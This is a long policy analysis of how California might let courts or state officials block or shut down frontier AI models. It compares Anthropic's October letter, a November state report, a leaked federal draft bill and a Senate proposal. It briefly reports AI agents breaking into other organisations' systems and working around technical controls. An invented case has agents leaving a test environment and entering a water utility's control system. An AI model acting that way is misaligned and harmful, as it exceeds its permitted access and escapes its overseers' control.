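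A state agency could order a shutdown faster than a court could, and it could build up technical knowledge from incident reports and evaluators' findings. But the same officials would assess the danger, demand a fix, decide whether the company had complied and impose the shutdown. A mistaken or politically motivated order could do a lot of damage before a judge saw it. The federal restrictions on Anthropic's models in June also took effect without a judge's review.

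The Legislature could combine the two by borrowing the provisional block from Anthropic's June framework and letting officials' orders expire after, say, seven days unless a judge upheld them. The state could then act quickly but would still have to prove its case. Choosing the deadline would be the hard part, because an evaluator might need weeks to establish why a model had misbehaved, and every extra day would be costly for a company that turned out to be right.

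### An illustrative case

The following case is invented, and it fills some gaps in both proposals with assumptions.

A developer is testing an unreleased model. On Monday morning, the evaluator working in its offices discovers that several agents running on the model have left the test environment and entered a water utility's control system. They have changed nothing, and no one is hurt. The developer disables those agents but keeps using the model for its own engineering work. It blames a badly configured test, but the evaluator believes that the model is at fault and that other agents could do the same.

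Under the October letter, the evaluator reports the risk to the attorney general on Monday afternoon, and state lawyers spend Tuesday deciding whether it could soon lead to catastrophe. If the new law borrowed SB 53's definition, they would have to connect the break-in to a foreseeable risk of mass casualties or enormous damage. Someone who controlled a water system could plausibly cause such harm, but these agents had not tried to.

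On Wednesday the attorney general goes to court. California judges can issue temporary restraining orders within a day or so in urgent civil cases. Suppose the new law allows the same here. At a hearing on Thursday, the developer shows the judge its evidence about the faulty test. The judge is not sure who is right, and bars the developer from giving the model internet access until a fuller hearing two weeks later. The engineers can keep using it offline. The developer was free to run the model however it liked until that ruling, and could have continued if the judge had found the evidence for a restriction too weak.

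Under the November report, the developer has until Wednesday to report the incident, or until Tuesday if it counts as an imminent catastrophic risk. Suppose the evaluator can also alert the state directly, and does so on Monday. By that evening, officials have told the developer to cut off internet access for every agent running on the model. The developer refuses, arguing that this would halt most of its engineering work. On Tuesday morning, the officials order a shutdown.

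The developer turns the model off and sues. It has to persuade a judge that the officials were wrong, and its engineers cannot use the model even offline in the meantime. If the evaluator was right, the order may have prevented another break-in on Tuesday or Wednesday. If the test was badly configured, the developer has lost days or weeks of work to a mistake that no independent body checked.

The outcome changes if the developer agrees to cut off internet access on Monday. The officials would then have no refusal to justify a shutdown, and the model would be under the same restriction that the judge imposed on Thursday in the other version, but three days earlier and without a lawsuit. For a company willing to cooperate, the threat of a shutdown could matter more than the order itself. The threat could also push a company to accept a restriction it considered unjustified, since refusing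 could get its whole model shut down.

The process in the October letter begins with an evaluator's report. If the evaluator missed the break-in and an employee of the developer reported it to the state, the attorney general might have to wait for the evaluator to investigate before going to court. Under the November report, as Politico described it, officials could make their own determination and act on the employee's evidence. That would be valuable if the employee was right, but officials would have to judge a technical dispute without the independent assessment that Anthropic's proposal depends on.

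## How did other AI developers and industry groups respond?

OpenAI sent Newsom its own recommendations on 20 October, five days after the date on Anthropic's letter. The text of OpenAI's recommendations does not appear to be public. Stanciuc, citing Politico, reports that OpenAI backed shutdown controls and auditors inside AI companies, but not court orders to block risky models.

This does not show that OpenAI opposed court orders. In his September order, Newsom asked about kill switches and on-site evaluators but not about courts, so OpenAI could answer his questions without mentioning them. Anthropic's proposal was also still private on 20 October, a week before Politico reported it, so OpenAI may not have known about it.

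OpenAI had a reason to avoid the subject. Its agents had broken into other organisations' systems, so it could expect to be among the first companies an attorney general would take to court. But Anthropic had also disclosed incidents of its own, and it still proposed letting courts block risky models.

It is also unclear who OpenAI thought should decide when to use shutdown controls. Newsom's office had asked about a mechanism that companies would develop, so OpenAI was probably endorsing the idea that developers should be able to turn off their own models, not that the state should be able to order a shutdown.

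If so, the measures on OpenAI's reported list would not let anyone outside a company force it to shut down a model that an evaluator working inside the company considers dangerous. The company would have a reliable off switch and an expert urging its use, but it could disagree and leave the model running. Anthropic would let the attorney general take that dispute to a judge, while the November report would let state officials settle it. OpenAI may have suggested its own solution, but the press accounts do not mention one.

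Both companies want auditors working inside AI companies, which makes the auditors' independence more important. Rif Saurous of the auditing nonprofit METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, Johnson reports. Anthropic proposed addressing this by paying auditors through a state-run fund. Press accounts do not report how OpenAI would pay them.

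### How OpenAI's position on state rules changed

OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 in August 2024, when the bill would have let the attorney general ask a judge for an injunction against a developer. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told Wiener that rules for frontier models should come from the federal government. But some former employees warned Newsom and the leaders of both houses of the Legislature in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (2024) that AI companies might create systems that posed a risk of "unprecedented cyberattacks".

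In 2025, while SB 53 was before the Legislature, OpenAI, through its chief global affairs officer, asked Newsom to align California's rules with those of other governments (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). Newsom signed SB 53 that September. Anthropic was the only major AI company to support it publicly, according to Axios' *Newsom signs major California AI bill* (2025).

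By the summer of 2026, OpenAI was praising state laws. *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) credited California, New York and Illinois with helping to move the country towards a "common baseline". It called this "reverse federalism", meaning that states agree on safeguards while the federal government works towards a national standard. The article appeared on 15 July, so OpenAI had become more supportive of state rules before it publicly acknowledged, six days later, that its agent had attacked Hugging Face.

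In an August article quoted by Newsweek, OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and wrote that highly capable agents could now "work around technical controls". Later that month, it proposed that California amend SB 53 to "expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). OpenAI had opposed that law before it passed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

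OpenAI said it aimed to "raise the safety and security bar across the industry". Fortune (2026) also reported one expert's view that safety might be only part of the motive. People often suspect that large companies that ask for regulation can absorb its cost more easily than their competitors. SB 53 limits that advantage by exempting lower-revenue developers from its heaviest requirements. But a permanent on-site auditor would be a much heavier expense for a company just above the revenue threshold than for OpenAI.

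In September, OpenAI endorsed four California bills and called on Congress to set mandatory national rules, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*. One bill would create a framework for independent safety assessments, and another would set standards for AI auditors. These descriptions match SB 813 and AB 1405, which Newsom signed that month. The other two concerned children's use of companion chatbots and screening against AI-enabled biological threats.

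OpenAI's October support for auditors was consistent with its position a month earlier, although placing them inside companies goes further than SB 813's apparently voluntary system. OpenAI has said much less about court powers. It opposed SB 1047 as a whole, and reports of its later requests for stronger rules do not mention injunctions.

### Anthropic's comment on the November report

According to Johnson, Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, Tino Cuéllar, welcomed the November report as a step forward on independent evaluation and similar questions.

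Before joining Anthropic, Cuéllar had advised Newsom on the same subject by co-writing the June 2025 expert report, according to a press release from the Governor of California (2025). In November 2026 he was speaking for Anthropic, which the new recommendations would regulate.

Praising the report's work on independent evaluation does not mean endorsing every recommendation. Anthropic had asked for outside auditors in its October letter, so it had good reason to welcome that part of the November report. The state shutdown order, however, would let officials stop a model without first persuading a judge. Anthropic had criticised the federal government's June order for lacking a transparent and fair process, and could make the same complaint about a state order unless the law included safeguards.

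Newsom's office also published a comment by Jason Wolfe, who wrote that he "personally" strongly supported many of the report's ideas and planned to advocate for them. The office's collection of reactions does not name his employer. Because he was speaking for himself, his comment does not establish any company's position.

### Other companies and trade groups

Rozen's account of the October letter mentions no submission from Google, Meta, Microsoft or SpaceXAI, and no comment from TechNet, Chamber of Progress, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), NetChoice or the industry's political committees. A separate search for a statement from TechNet, which represents technology companies, also found nothing. Rozen's story is short, and any of these organisations could have written to Newsom privately or commented later, so their views on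 a court order are unclear.

In 2024, Google, Meta, TechNet, Chamber of Progress and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 1047. Elon Musk, whose company xAI later became part of SpaceX, supported it in a post on X that August, although he called it a "tough call". The bill combined injunctions with audits, safety duties and large fines, so these positions do not show what each thought of injunctions alone.

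According to an opinion column carried by ArcaMax, the technology industry spent millions on lobbying and legal fights, tried unsuccessfully to stop SB 53, and threatened to leave California if the state imposed rules. But companies may not respond to a new bill as they did to earlier ones. OpenAI, for example, went from opposing SB 53 to asking for a stronger version in about a year.

### Conflicting state laws

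The industry's main arguments against state AI rules predate both the October letter and the November report, but they would also apply to a law based on either.

In August 2025, OpenAI (2025) warned that a "patchwork of state rules" could slow innovation without improving safety. It compared the roughly 1,000 bills then moving through state legislatures to state-by-state rules on transistors that might have hindered California's aerospace industry during the Space Race.

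A power to block models makes this problem worse than a duty to report incidents does, because a block is hard to confine to one state. The federal order in June covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic turned off both models for everyone. A developer might respond the same way to a California order against releasing a model. An order to stop building a model would affect future customers everywhere. One California judge, or one state official under the November report, could therefore decide for the whole country.

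On the other hand, a block is less likely than reporting rules to create contradictory duties. Two states can require different reports on different deadlines, and a company must then produce both. If only one state blocks a model, the company can obey without breaking another state's law, unless that law requires it to keep the model running. The stronger objection is that the strictest state would effectively set national policy.

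SB 53 partly addresses duplication by allowing the Office of Emergency Services to accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard in place of the state's own incident-reporting rules. Legislators could extend that approach to evaluations, so that a developer would not have to pay for the same tests twice. Applying it to shutdowns would be harder. Federal officials might decide that a model was safe when California's attorney general did not, so the law would have to specify whose judgement prevailed.

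Newsom wanted Congress to adopt California's framework or treat it as a minimum. A federal minimum would guarantee everyone some protection, but rules would still vary by state because each state could add stricter ones. To make the rules uniform, Congress would have to stop states from going further, which would harm safety if the federal rules turned out to be weak.

Anthropic also wants national rules, but has not treated their absence as a reason to oppose state laws. It supported SB 53, and when Newsom signed the bill, the company's head of policy, Jack Clark, said that "federal standards remain essential", Axios reported. OpenAI later took a similar position when it praised "reverse federalism", which treats state laws as a step towards a national standard. That approach depends on states copying one another closely, but New York and Illinois might accept California's reporting rules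 and still reject its shutdown power.

Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification organizations (IVOs), expected this dispute. In his comment on the November report, published by the Governor of California, he predicted debates over state and federal power and disagreements about "logistics, timing, and costs". He argued that AI was advancing too quickly to keep waiting and urged both levels of government to act. His argument does not settle which government should have the final say over a model.

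### Cost and innovation

The cost to developers would depend heavily on whether the state used its powers. But every covered company would have to pay for evaluators, reports and shutdown drills, even if its models never caused trouble. According to Johnson, the November report would also add a surcharge to auditors' fees to fund CalCompute, a public cloud computing project. A developer could reasonably object that the surcharge would not make its models safer.

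Parag Amin, a lawyer who commented to Newsweek on kill switches, compared them to the fire extinguishers that businesses must keep for emergencies. This is a good reply to complaints about the cost of building a shutdown mechanism, since the state already requires many companies to buy safety equipment they hope never to use. It is a less persuasive defence of the state shutdown order, which is more like a fire inspector closing a building than an owner deciding to use an extinguisher.

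A court order blocking a model could cost a large developer far more than paying its auditors. Customers might move to a competitor within days, and an order that stopped development could delay the company's next product. Such orders should be rare under Anthropic's proposal, because the attorney general would need evidence of a near-term catastrophe. The November report might lead to more of them, depending on how the Legislature defined an emergency.

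Anthropic had its own financial interest in these details. Rozen notes that it was preparing to sell shares to the public when it wrote to Newsom. Letting courts block models would create a new risk for investors. But investors had already seen the federal government restrict two of the company's models without a hearing, and a process with a judge and published rules might worry them less than another sudden order.

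By October, the two companies had a harder time objecting to safety rules for slowing innovation, because their chief executives had both backed a slowdown in September. They could still argue that a particular rule would cause delay without reducing risk. Companies that had not called for a slowdown could still object to any delay, especially if they were trying to catch up.

The threat to leave California is also weaker than it appears. A company that moved its headquarters would probably still want customers in the state, and California could regulate what it offered them. Moving could matter more if a court tried to stop work inside the company, because a California judge would find it harder to enforce an order if the engineers and computers were in another state. A company could therefore most plausibly leave to avoid an order to stop building a model, which is the furthest-reaching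 part of Anthropic's proposal.

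## What did safety advocates and policy researchers say?

Safety advocates argued that autumn about letting courts block AI models, but they were responding to a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Politico published the draft on 16 October, the day after the date on the letter to Newsom. Like the California proposal, the draft would require the government to persuade a judge before it could stop a model. Most of the criticism came within four days, a week before Politico reported the letter, so the critics were not responding to the California proposal, though some of their objections also apply to it.

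### Anthropic's draft federal bill

Anthropic's leaked draft AI bill gives the US Commerce Department the role that the October letter gives California's attorney general. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the department would have to petition a federal court to block a model, and that no other agency or official could suspend one. The judge would sit in Washington, DC, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026).

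The department would need to show a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) lists the only three sources of risk that would count: a biological weapon, a cyberattack, and a model evading its developer's controls. Independent evaluators would register with the department and examine developers' models periodically. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have to report it within 72 hours of completing its assessment.

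*Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) gives 29 September as the date of the last edit to the text. If that date reflects Anthropic's own work, the company last edited the draft about two weeks before it wrote to Newsom. The draft uses a threshold of 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of SB 53's, and the same $500 million revenue figure as SB 53.

| Question | October letter, as reported | Draft federal bill |
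|---|---|---|
| Who asks the judge? | California's attorney general | The Commerce Department |
| How close must catastrophe be? | Near-term | Imminent |
| What could an order stop? | Release, use inside the company, or further work | Release or use |
| How long would an order last? | No detail | 45 days |
| Who pays evaluators? | Developers, through a state-run fund | Developers may pay directly if the fee does not depend on the result |

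An Anthropic spokesperson told Politico that the bill represented the proposals in the company's June framework and called them "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". But the draft bill left out some of the framework's stronger options, such as a provisional block before a court ruling.

### Evaluators without a licence

Critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, the main AI safety bill before Congress, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called Anthropic's draft much weaker. Both bills require outside evaluators, but Anthropic's sets no standards or licensing requirements for them, so evaluators could certify themselves.

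Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Anthropic had warned of the same problem, "evaluator shopping", in its June framework and suggested remedies. According to Hashim, the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators under the draft.

Lenient evaluators would also weaken the power to block models. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that an evaluator chosen by the developer would probably be "the only eyes the government will have inside the lab" (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). If that evaluator missed a danger or played it down, the department might never have enough evidence to go to court.

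This objection applies less to the October letter, because developers would not pay their auditors directly. California could also require the auditors to be independent verification organizations (IVOs), which the state must designate.

The critics liked some parts of the draft. Hashim thought it improved on the FRONTIER Act's treatment of company security, models that escape containment, and automated AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged it stronger than the Act in some ways and weaker in others, but "not clearly superior to passing nothing" because of the state laws it would override.

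### Could a court act before the harm?

The critics mainly objected that the draft would make a dangerous model very hard to block. A court that has to wait until catastrophe is imminent may be too late to prevent it.

Under such a test, a court can act before anyone is hurt, since judges often issue orders to prevent injuries that have not yet happened. But it is hard to decide when a risk becomes imminent. Suppose an evaluator finds that an unreleased model can guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus, but nobody is known to be planning an attack. The judge can block the release if it is enough that many people would be able to make the weapon next week, but not if "imminent" means that an attack is on its way. By the time the police discover a plot, the plotters may already have used the model.

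A court order would come too late to stop an attack already under way. An agent breaking into a power grid is an imminent danger under any definition, but the evaluator must assess it, the department must prepare a case, and the court must hear it. The developer would have to stop the agent long before then. The power to block a model is therefore most useful against dangers that are serious and close but still leave time for a lawsuit, and a narrow definition of "imminent" could exclude most of those.

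Hashim also saw obstacles in the draft's requirements that the department make its own detailed case, separate from the evaluator's findings, and that the judge decide every question "without deference" to either. The no-deference rule would protect a developer from a judge who simply trusted officials, but it would also leave someone without technical training to settle disputes that divide specialists.

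The judge would also have to consider the harm an order would cause to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, who had defended SB 1047's injunctions in 2024 and was now general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He objected that it did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. A judge would probably do so anyway, because courts normally weigh the consequences of both granting and refusing an injunction. But if the law mentions only the harm of granting one, the developer's lawyers can argue that Congress deliberately left out the harm of refusing.

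#### The comparison with workplace safety

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied in a post that Mowshowitz quoted at length. He said the company wanted courts to be able to act quickly in an emergency, as they can with urgent workplace or chemical hazards, but also wanted to guard against abuse of a substantial power. He agreed that the standard of proof should not be so high that officials could never use the power in a real emergency.

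Workplace law offers a way around the problem with "imminent". Section 13 of the Occupational Safety and Health Act lets the labor secretary ask a federal court to stop a danger that could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious physical harm immediately, or before ordinary enforcement could eliminate it. Under the second part of that test, a danger can qualify because other remedies are too slow, even if no accident is about to happen. An AI law with similar wording could let a judge block the virus-making model before its release, on the grounds that no later step would reliably undo the damage.

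Mowshowitz rejected the comparison with workplace safety law, because workplace hazards are "ordinary amounts of danger" while a mistake with frontier AI could be permanent. He noted that the workplace law at least allows a temporary order without notice to the employer. He wanted the government to take a model down first and argue afterwards. He thought the federal restrictions on Fable 5 in June showed that officials could already do this, but in a "terrible ad hoc fashion". He thought a formal power, with a quick way to challenge it in court, would be much better.

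American safety law has a version of that approach too. Under the Federal Mine Safety and Health Act, an inspector who finds an imminent danger can immediately order miners out of the affected area, and the mine's operator can challenge the order later. The state shutdown order in the November report resembles this power. But a mine inspector can usually see the hazard, and mistakenly shutting down a popular AI model would be far more disruptive than mistakenly clearing one section of a mine.

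Cimino also defended the size of the harm required, saying that Anthropic had taken the threshold directly from California law. The figures match those in SB 53, but that law refers to a "material" risk, not an imminent one, and includes chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. SB 53 also uses the definition mainly to determine which risks developers must assess and disclose, whereas the draft would use the same figures to determine which models a court could stop. Taken literally, the test would not let a court block a model that was about to help someone kill 40 people, unless more people were at risk of serious injury or the damage could exceed $1 billion. Cimino accepted that it was "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds".

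### A federal bill that would have overridden the letter

The draft would override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not those on child safety or civil rights. Hashim reports that it would override SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois. The FRONTIER Act would do much the same, so overriding state laws does not by itself make the draft the weaker bill.

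Anthropic's federal draft differed in that it would also have barred state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Anthropic contradicted this in its October letter by asking California to give its courts that power.

Anthropic may have wanted California's courts to fill the gap until Congress acted. In June, it had argued that state rules should stand unless Congress passed something at least as rigorous as the company's own proposals (Quartz, 2026). Anthropic presented the draft as a version of those proposals, so it could have argued that passing the draft met this condition. Congress might then have abolished a court process that California had spent a year creating.

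Calvin thought the draft would probably make it harder to get a court order restricting a frontier model than it is under existing law. SB 53 does not expressly authorize such orders, so in California the draft would mostly have blocked future laws. It might also have prevented judges from using the state's more general laws to restrict models.

The draft would also have been hard to strengthen, because the Commerce Department could not have set standards for what counts as a safe model. Only Congress could have fixed the rules if they proved too weak. Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside auditing, said that a law overriding state protections should at least create a federal system "that can evolve in time". Others wanted states to keep acting on their own. Rubenstein (2026) argued in *The Myth of Inevitability* in November that unless Congress acts, states have a moral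 duty to protect their citizens from AI's dangers.

#### Anthropic's promised rewrite

Four days after the leak, Stanciuc reported that Anthropic would rewrite the override wording. Cimino had called it "not precise enough" and wanted to make clearer that states would keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a developer's ability to shut down a model. The first change would help protect California's IVO system, and the second would let the state require a kill switch. Cimino did not mention state court orders.

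He also said that the draft would not replace the government's national security powers or export controls. If so, the Commerce Department could still restrict a model without a judge, as it had in June. That complicates Mowshowitz's view, quoted by Hashim, that Anthropic was "more afraid that the government might enforce rules against Anthropic" than that enforcement against everyone would be weak. The draft might have protected the company from a new blocking power, but officials would have kept the one they had already used against it.

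Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in a post on X on 6 December, California time, admitting that the company should not have presented the text as a seemingly complete bill and that the text's override clauses were too broad. The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) translated the post in *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026). Amodei had not read the draft, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*, and said that his staff had gone beyond what he intended after some congressional offices asked for legislative language.

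Amodei denied that Anthropic had given up on stricter regulation. He promised to support waiting periods to slow recursive self-improvement, and evaluators inside AI companies with access similar to that of employees. He also wrote that federal law should mainly set a minimum for the states, not a maximum. If Anthropic applied that principle to blocking models, California could let its courts stop a model even when federal officials chose not to act. Cimino's narrower list of changes in October had left that in doubt.

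### Reactions to the November report

Newsom's office released the November report and published a page of responses to it the next day. The office's headline described the respondents as leaders who "celebrate" the framework, so the page doesn't show how many specialists agreed with them. Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026) rewrote that page without adding any critics.

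Jay Shooster, executive director of Citizen Safe AI, offered the most sweeping praise, saying that Newsom could become "one of the most important people in history" if he got the recommendations into law. His published comment does not discuss any particular recommendation.

Bullock called the report "excellent". He had expected its treatment of the kill switch to be "kind of silly" but was pleasantly surprised to find useful ideas about how emergency shutdown powers should work. Of the selected comments, his comes closest to judging the details of a state shutdown order, but he did not address whether a judge should approve one first.

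Bullock and AVERI had both criticized Anthropic's federal draft a month earlier, and the report differs from that draft on the points they criticized. AVERI particularly welcomed the report for combining minimum standards set by government with independent checks that companies meet them. The draft called for evaluators but no such standards. Their different reactions to the two documents therefore do not show that they prefer orders from officials to orders from courts.

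Thomas Woodside of Secure AI Project supported a list of recommendations that included state power to issue emergency orders. He also wanted changes to the scope of existing state laws, and urged Newsom and the Legislature to enact the recommendations immediately. His published comment does not rule out review by a judge, which the Legislature could add while still adopting everything on his list.

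Andrew Freedman of Fathom called the report a "full-throated endorsement of IVOs" and thought it as good as a report of its kind could be. He particularly praised Gillian Hadfield, one of the state's four expert advisers. Freedman's group promotes IVOs and AVERI promotes outside audits, so both had reason to welcome a plan to require independent evaluation. But both know the subject well, and AVERI had criticised a bill that required evaluators but set no standards for them.

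While discussing other proposals, critics of AI regulation had raised concerns that bear on the report. The investor David Sacks warned, according to EconoTimes, that safeguards for advanced systems could weigh more heavily on smaller companies and independent developers. That could become a problem in California if the state applied demanding standards to all AI companies. Cimino's point that the power to halt a model needs protection against abuse applies even more strongly to the state shutdown order, because officials could apparently use it before a judge had seen the evidence.

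#### AVERI's call for a special session

AVERI also wanted Newsom to act before he left office. "Frontier AI is not waiting on the legislative calendar," it wrote. It recommended that he call a special session of the Legislature or use his existing powers.

A special session could bring new rules into force much sooner. California's constitution lets the governor call one at any time on a specified subject, and a law passed there takes effect on the 91st day after the session ends. A law passed in the regular session in spring 2027 would normally take effect on 1 January 2028. Legislators could avoid that delay by passing it as an urgency measure, but this requires a two-thirds vote in each house.

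Under his existing powers, Newsom could tell state agencies to prepare faster, as he had in September, but mandatory evaluators and a new shutdown power would need legislation. With about seven weeks left in his term, a special session would have given legislators very little time to decide who should be able to stop a model, and on what evidence.

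## What did legislators and the incoming governor say?

No California legislator appears to have responded publicly to Anthropic's October letter. A search found no comments from Senators Scott Wiener and Jerry McNerney or Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the state's recent AI safety laws. All three wanted stronger safeguards, but in their published statements from that autumn, none took a clear position on whether a judge or state officials should decide when to stop a model. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised "real shutdown authority" without saying who would hold it. Two proposals in Congress from earlier that year gave the first decision to officials.

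### The Assembly hearing on SB 53

On 27 October, the day Politico reported the letter's contents, Bauer-Kahan chaired an Assembly oversight hearing on SB 53, where legislators questioned AI executives and outside experts about agents that had escaped their developers' control. *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* (Leathley, 2026) mentions the letter as background to the hearing. Bauer-Kahan objected to letting companies put their models "into the wild" and dealing with the consequences afterwards.

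That is an argument for acting before a model does harm. A court order against release or a state shutdown order would meet her objection. A stricter testing requirement might too, even if it gave nobody a new power to block models. She promised that her caucus would put forward a "comprehensive" package of bills as soon as the Legislature returned.

Legislators at the hearing also asked AI companies to help write the new rules. Anthropic had already offered its ideas to the governor, but only the Legislature could pass a bill.

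### The Senate hearing and pressure on auditors

The state Senate held its own hearing in October, where Rif Saurous of METR described the "soft pressure" on auditors. In the testimony that Johnson quotes, Saurous said this pressure exists because auditors want the companies "to continue to work with us". A company doesn't have to threaten an auditor to create it, because the auditor knows that the company can choose somebody else next time.

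Published accounts do not show whether senators discussed court orders or shutdown powers. Johnson gives only October as the hearing's date, so it may have taken place before Anthropic wrote to Newsom.

The testimony still matters for Anthropic's proposal, which relies on an evaluator to report dangers. An evaluator under soft pressure is unlikely to invent a clean result, but it might describe a danger as "a concern for future models" when the evidence supports "a near-term risk of catastrophe". The attorney general could go to court over a near-term risk, but probably not over a concern for future models.

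Auditors depend on AI companies for more than fees. When METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face, it used about $400,000 worth of API credits, which pay for access to a company's models. OpenAI provided the credits free, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026), and METR worked with a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. This doesn't mean that METR softened its findings, but a state-run fund that paid only auditors' salaries would leave them relying on the companies for their most expensive tool.

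Auditors also need access to the company's systems. Lau and colleagues report that in September Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators embedded access, and that Sam Altman said OpenAI would match the commitment. A company can withdraw access it grants voluntarily, so an evaluator would have less to lose by publishing bad news if the law guaranteed that access.

The November report recommended that the state license auditors and revoke the licenses of any that lost their independence or technical expertise. It also suggested that the state consider assigning evaluations itself, so that companies would no longer hire their own auditors. State assignment comes closest to solving the problem Saurous described, because a company could not punish a critical auditor by replacing it.

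It would also make auditors depend on the state for work. If officials publicly called a model dangerous and then assigned an auditor to examine it, an auditor hoping for more assignments might hesitate to tell them they were wrong. Under the November report's shutdown power, that auditor could be the only independent expert to examine the evidence before officials act. Random assignment, which Anthropic suggested in its June framework, would reduce the pressure from both sides.

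### McNerney and Wiener before the letter

State Sen. Jerry McNerney, a Democrat from Pleasanton, made his clearest statement in September, when Newsom signed SB 813. His office quoted him as saying that California was taking the lead in assessing AI's risks because Washington "is unable or unwilling to do so". SB 813 does not specify who may stop a model if an independent verification organization (IVO) finds a serious danger. The October letter and the November report each offer an answer, and McNerney's support for IVOs is compatible with both.

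Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, published a letter on 4 September with four legislators from New York and Illinois, urging frontier developers to set up a joint safety framework immediately. In the letter, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) argued that AI was likely to advance faster than governments could respond, and that the companies had "the technical expertise and the moral responsibility" to act. They did not see the framework as a replacement for legislation. Three of the five had written their own states' AI safety laws, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact*.

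Relying on a pact is risky because competitors who agree to hold back a product invite antitrust claims. Later that month, after Amodei and Altman backed a slowdown, four paying subscribers to AI chatbots filed a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The subscribers alleged that the companies had broken antitrust law by coordinating the slowdown, Lau and colleagues report. A developer that pauses a model because a judge or state agency ordered it to would have a much stronger defence.

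Of the three California legislators, Wiener has the clearest record on who should decide whether to block a model. His SB 1047 would have let the attorney general ask a judge for an injunction, which is close to what Anthropic proposed two years later. But he wrote that bill before AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers, and he may now prefer a faster process.

### Becerra's pledge

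Becerra won the November election to succeed Newsom. In a statement published by the Governor of California on 19 November, he responded to the November report and did not mention Anthropic's letter. He called the recommendations "a starting point that I will build on" and promised early legislation on safety standards, independent verification and incident reporting, along with "real shutdown authority".

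The pledge does not specify a court, official or agency. Since Becerra was welcoming a report that recommended a state shutdown order, he probably had something similar in mind. But a law that let the attorney general obtain a court order would also give California a way to shut down a model, and Becerra could present it as keeping his promise.

Becerra ruled out leaving safety to the developers. He said companies "do not get to grade their own safety" and that trust comes from verification, "not pinky promises". A law that only required each developer to build a kill switch would fall short of his pledge, because the developer would still decide when to use it. Anthropic had also objected to such a law, but Becerra's statement does not rule out the state intervening earlier than Anthropic wanted.

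Becerra was California's attorney general from 2017 to 2021 and repeatedly asked judges to block policies of the first Trump administration. Under Anthropic's proposal, his old office would decide whether to take a developer to court. As governor, though, he would have more influence over a shutdown order if it came from an agency whose head he had appointed.

Becerra will matter more than any single legislator, because a bill creating either power will need his signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto. He said he would "calibrate further where the evidence says we need to", so he had not committed to every detail of the November report.

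### The bills introduced on 7 December

California legislators took a clearer position on 7 December, the day they returned to Sacramento. One of their bills, the Assure Act, would place outside auditors in major AI companies and extend the state's rules to more companies and to the development of models, according to Washenko's *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (2026). It would also let state officials halt a model's training in an emergency, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *California lawmakers introduce Assure Act to place auditors inside AI firms* (2026), which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report.

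As described, the bill combines parts of both proposals. State officials would decide, as in the November report, and they could stop work on an unreleased model, as a judge could under the October letter. The summary does not mention a judge.

KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a package that includes emergency shutdown plans for unsafe AI and a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta and a state senator introduced a bill to slow AI development, and refers to "speed limits". Bonta's office would bring the cases under Anthropic's proposal, but it is unclear whether his bill would give it that role.

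### The Senate proposal

The bipartisan proposal that US senators were debating in September 2026 reverses the order of steps in Anthropic's proposal. According to Rozen, the federal government would first block a model's release, and the company could then challenge the decision in federal court.

| Step | October letter, as reported | Senate proposal, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An evaluator reports a risk to the attorney general | The government decides that a model is unsafe |
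| 2 | The attorney general asks a judge to stop the model | The government blocks the model's release |
| 3 | The judge decides whether to issue an order | The company may ask a federal judge to lift the block |
| If nobody goes to court | The model stays available | The model stays blocked |

The order matters most when the evidence is unclear. Suppose an evaluator finds that a model helped with one dangerous step in making a virus, and specialists disagree about whether an amateur could complete the rest. A judge who cannot tell which side is right would normally refuse the attorney general's request, and the developer could release the model. Under the Senate proposal, the model would probably stay blocked, because the company would be the one asking the judge to lift the block.

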